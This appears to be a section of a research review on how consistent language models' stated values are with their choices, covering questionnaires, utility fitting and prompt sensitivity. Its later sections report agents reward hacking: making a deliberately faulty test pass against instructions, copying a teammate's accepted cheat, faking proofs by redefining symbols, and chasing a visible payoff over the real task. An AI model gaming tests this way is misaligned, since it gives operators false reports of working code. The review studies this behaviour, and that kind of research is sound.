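People answering a values questionnaire can draw on years of their own choices and how they felt about them. A model learns its answers from human text and human judgments of its replies, so it may repeat what people usually say about their values, or what raters like to read from an assistant, without describing its own behavior. We would expect the correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings even if the model had only learned the usual answers. Some of the portraits are also hard to apply to a model. A person who wants expensive things can save up for them, but it is unclear what a model would do differently if it valued wealth.

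The questionnaire is meant to measure differences between people, and the participants differed widely, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. The correlation in choices between every pair of models was at least 0.99. When respondents are this similar, their scores are little help in predicting how their behavior will differ, just as approval of picking up litter was little help in Bickman's study.

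The wording of the instructions also affected the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices of action. Across five wordings, the scores typically varied by 9.3 percent of their average, compared with 2.5 percent for how often the models chose each value's actions. Still, each model's ratings in English and Chinese correlated at 0.95 or higher. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, and the main doubt is whether it describes anything besides the models' answers to questionnaires.

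### The same answers can look consistent or inconsistent

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 narrower values in 132 settings, each of which combined a country with a topic such as work or health. They asked each model how much it agreed with a value, then separately had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power when the setting was health in Nigeria, but chose the action that expressed it.

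Each model's answer about a value conflicted with its choice of action in only 14 to 19 percent of cases. Shen and colleagues still report substantial gaps because their main measure was the F1 score, which here depends on how often a model rejected the same value both times. Suppose a model rejects 10 of 100 values when asked about them and chooses the opposing action for 10, but only 5 values are in both groups. Its answers match for 90 values, but its F1 score is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.5.

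This is why GPT-4o-mini could have an F1 score of only 0.56 when 85 percent of its answers matched, and the older GPT-3.5 only 0.18 when 81 percent did. The percentages overstate the models' consistency, because a model that endorsed everything would match every time. Judged by F1, the models look less consistent than most readers would assume. Shen and colleagues note that random answers would score only about 0.3.

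The direction of the mismatches also differed between models. Of GPT-3.5's 1,421 mismatches, 1,385 involved values that it rejected when asked but followed when choosing an action. Of the 1,106 mismatches for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 903 involved values that it endorsed when asked but did not follow when choosing an action. Claude's pattern might be explained by situations that did not activate the values it endorsed, but this would not explain why GPT-3.5 acted on values it had rejected.

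Some of the actions may have been poor examples of the values they were meant to express. For work in India, one action meant to express social power was making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. A model could reject dominance over others and still endorse these things as part of a manager's job. Reviewers with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88 percent of 90 sampled actions correct, so such errors could account for some of the mismatches.

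### Does reasoning first close the gap?

If a value fails to affect a reply because nothing brought it up, reasoning before replying should make it more likely to have an effect. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this with 4,941 scenarios in which someone wants advice. For each scenario, a model first stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of Schwartz's ten values. It also wrote two replies, one directly and one after four steps of reasoning. Another model then judged which values the replies encouraged or discouraged.

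The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in 500 of the scenarios. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, and a perfect match would be 1.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

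Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three models and slightly better for Gemini 3 Flash, and all four differences were significant. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply, while security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. It is hard to argue that the first three values were inactive, since the model had just written about them. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback favors socially acceptable replies and so filters out values that serve the self.

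But good advice often leaves things out, and a short reply can hardly encourage six or seven values at once. Someone advising a friend about a new job might consider how much status it would bring, decide that it doesn't matter much, and never mention it. The researchers scored any value missing from a reply as neutral, so if a model had said it would encourage that value, leaving it out counted as a mismatch.

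The mismatch between GPT-4o's stated values and its direct replies was also fairly small, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (every value reversed). That is about the same as three of the ten values being one step off, such as neutral instead of encouraged.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The strongest evidence for stable priorities comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each one.

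They assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ uses the bell curve to convert a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and each has a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between the averages is 0.6 / 0.85 = 0.71 standard deviations, and the model should choose the first outcome 76 percent of the time. The researchers fit the averages and variances to some of the choices, then check whether they predict the rest. If a model has cyclic preferences, like those in the classic money pump, the fit will be poor because no set of utilities can produce such preferences.

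The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent that random choices would produce on average. The largest models also named the outcome with the highest utility in more than 60 percent of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum. GPT-4o's ranking barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabeled the options or put a long software log before the question.

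These results are good evidence that large models don't answer at random, but not that each value has a single weight. Mazeika and colleagues gave each of the 500 outcomes its own utility, whereas the fixed-weight model would have to predict all 500 utilities from the weights of a few values. Their questions also describe outcomes rather than situations in which someone has to act. A log about a problem with plotting software is irrelevant to how much poverty matters, so we can learn little from its lack of effect about what a relevant change in circumstances would do.

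The method also averages out some inconsistency. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is right because the models are indifferent in these cases, and they show that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. I find that convincing, but it means that the models' coherence is partly a property of their average answers, as it is for people whose states vary from moment to moment.

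### Ten American lives for one Japanese life?

Mazeika and colleagues also used their method to estimate how much of one good models would trade for another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, though it may deny favoring any country when asked directly.

They got this figure by fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((difference in b)/a). If the difference in b is 1.15, the exchange rate is about 3 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.5. A smaller a means the model responds less to the number of lives, so the same bias toward a country produces a more extreme exchange rate. A model that barely responded to the number of lives could therefore seem to value lives very unequally.

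Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that the models had to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that had one. They conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask.

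The neutral answers are not conclusive, because GPT-4o may have learned to give them as the proper response. On the other hand, even a slight preference could decide every forced choice between otherwise equal options, as in the experiments on health care. Choices between unequal numbers of people would be more informative than the neutral answers or the fitted exchange rates. For example, a model that uses nationality only to break ties would still save five Americans over one Japanese person.

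### Changing the format or the role

Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for only a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries surveyed, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither change is a reason for a model's values to differ, so the measure looks unreliable.

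The effect of roles is harder to interpret. Models playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach compared pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist versions of the same letter. The role significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, including individualism and long-term orientation. Khan and colleagues chose these roles because they thought the roles shouldn't affect views of a letter's quality. But a manager might want someone who will stay for years, while a coach might want the letter to stand out. Different preferences could be a sensible response to the role, which would fit context weights.

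Telling a model to play a role doesn't guarantee that it will show the values that go with that role. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with prompts optimized for the task, the models' answers differed from those of real people about twice as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave very similar answers for different countries, near the middle of most cultural dimensions.

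### One accepted cheat

The studies above measured answers and advice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, observed what AI agents did when they had to write working code. Most of these agents used much newer models than the earlier studies did. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer.

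In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. The table shows results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the 17 preregistered experiments.

| What the agent had | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| The problem and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
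| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Seeing a cheat accounts for only part of the rise in cheating from 7 to 94 percent, because the statement about acceptance also contributed. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one still raised cheating sharply, from 44 to 96 percent.

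These agents had some tendency to follow the rule, since they nearly always followed it when they worked alone. They may have done so partly because they hadn't thought of a way to cheat. But when Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, cheating rose only from 4 to 12 of 60 agents. So knowing how to cheat explains some of the effect, but probably not most of it.

An inactive value doesn't naturally explain the cheating either, because every agent's instructions ended with a ban on it. A warning from an honest teammate did reduce cheating, as an explicit reminder might. When the record had one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But the warning also told agents that the test was faulty and that a teammate objected. When the label showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of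 agents still cheated after a warning.

Competing instructions explain more of the results. The rule forbids the cheat, but the acceptance suggests that whoever runs the system doesn't mind. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. When Vaid added a note that the test was known to be faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. Even if an agent always gives the same weight to doing what its operators want, a label can change its behavior by changing what they seem to want. Similarly, the option to take money in List's dictator game may have made it more acceptable to give nothing. The experiments therefore show that behavior depends strongly on the situation, but they don't rule out fixed weights.

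They also show that this dependence varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The effect was mostly confined to a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The models' parameters never changed, so the agents were responding to text still in their context, and nothing suggests a lasting change in priorities.

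The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among agents proving mathematical conjectures. One agent redefined the symbols in a theorem so that it became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

### Can training make priorities more consistent?

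Developers can change a model's priorities by training it directly on choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on questions it hadn't seen rose from 73 to 91 percent. Those questions had the same format as the training questions and drew on the same list of 373 outcomes. To find out whether the new priorities hold more widely, researchers would have to test the trained model in situations like Vaid's, where it has to act on them.

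Another approach is to check the finished reply. Rakshit and colleagues had a group of models compare GPT-4o's direct replies with its stated values and rewrite the replies where they differed. The match rose from 0.45 to 0.58, whereas correcting only the reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.44. The same automated judge guided the rewriting and scored the results, which probably inflated the scores. Human raters who didn't know which reply was which also preferred the rewritten version about two thirds of the time, excluding ties.

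Training can also make a model's behavior depend more on the situation. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, used reinforcement learning on models that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in domains outside their training. This is close to what shard theory predicts, since a cue present during reward came to trigger the rewarded behavior. A developer who tested such a model only on tasks without a visible payoff could easily miss the problem.
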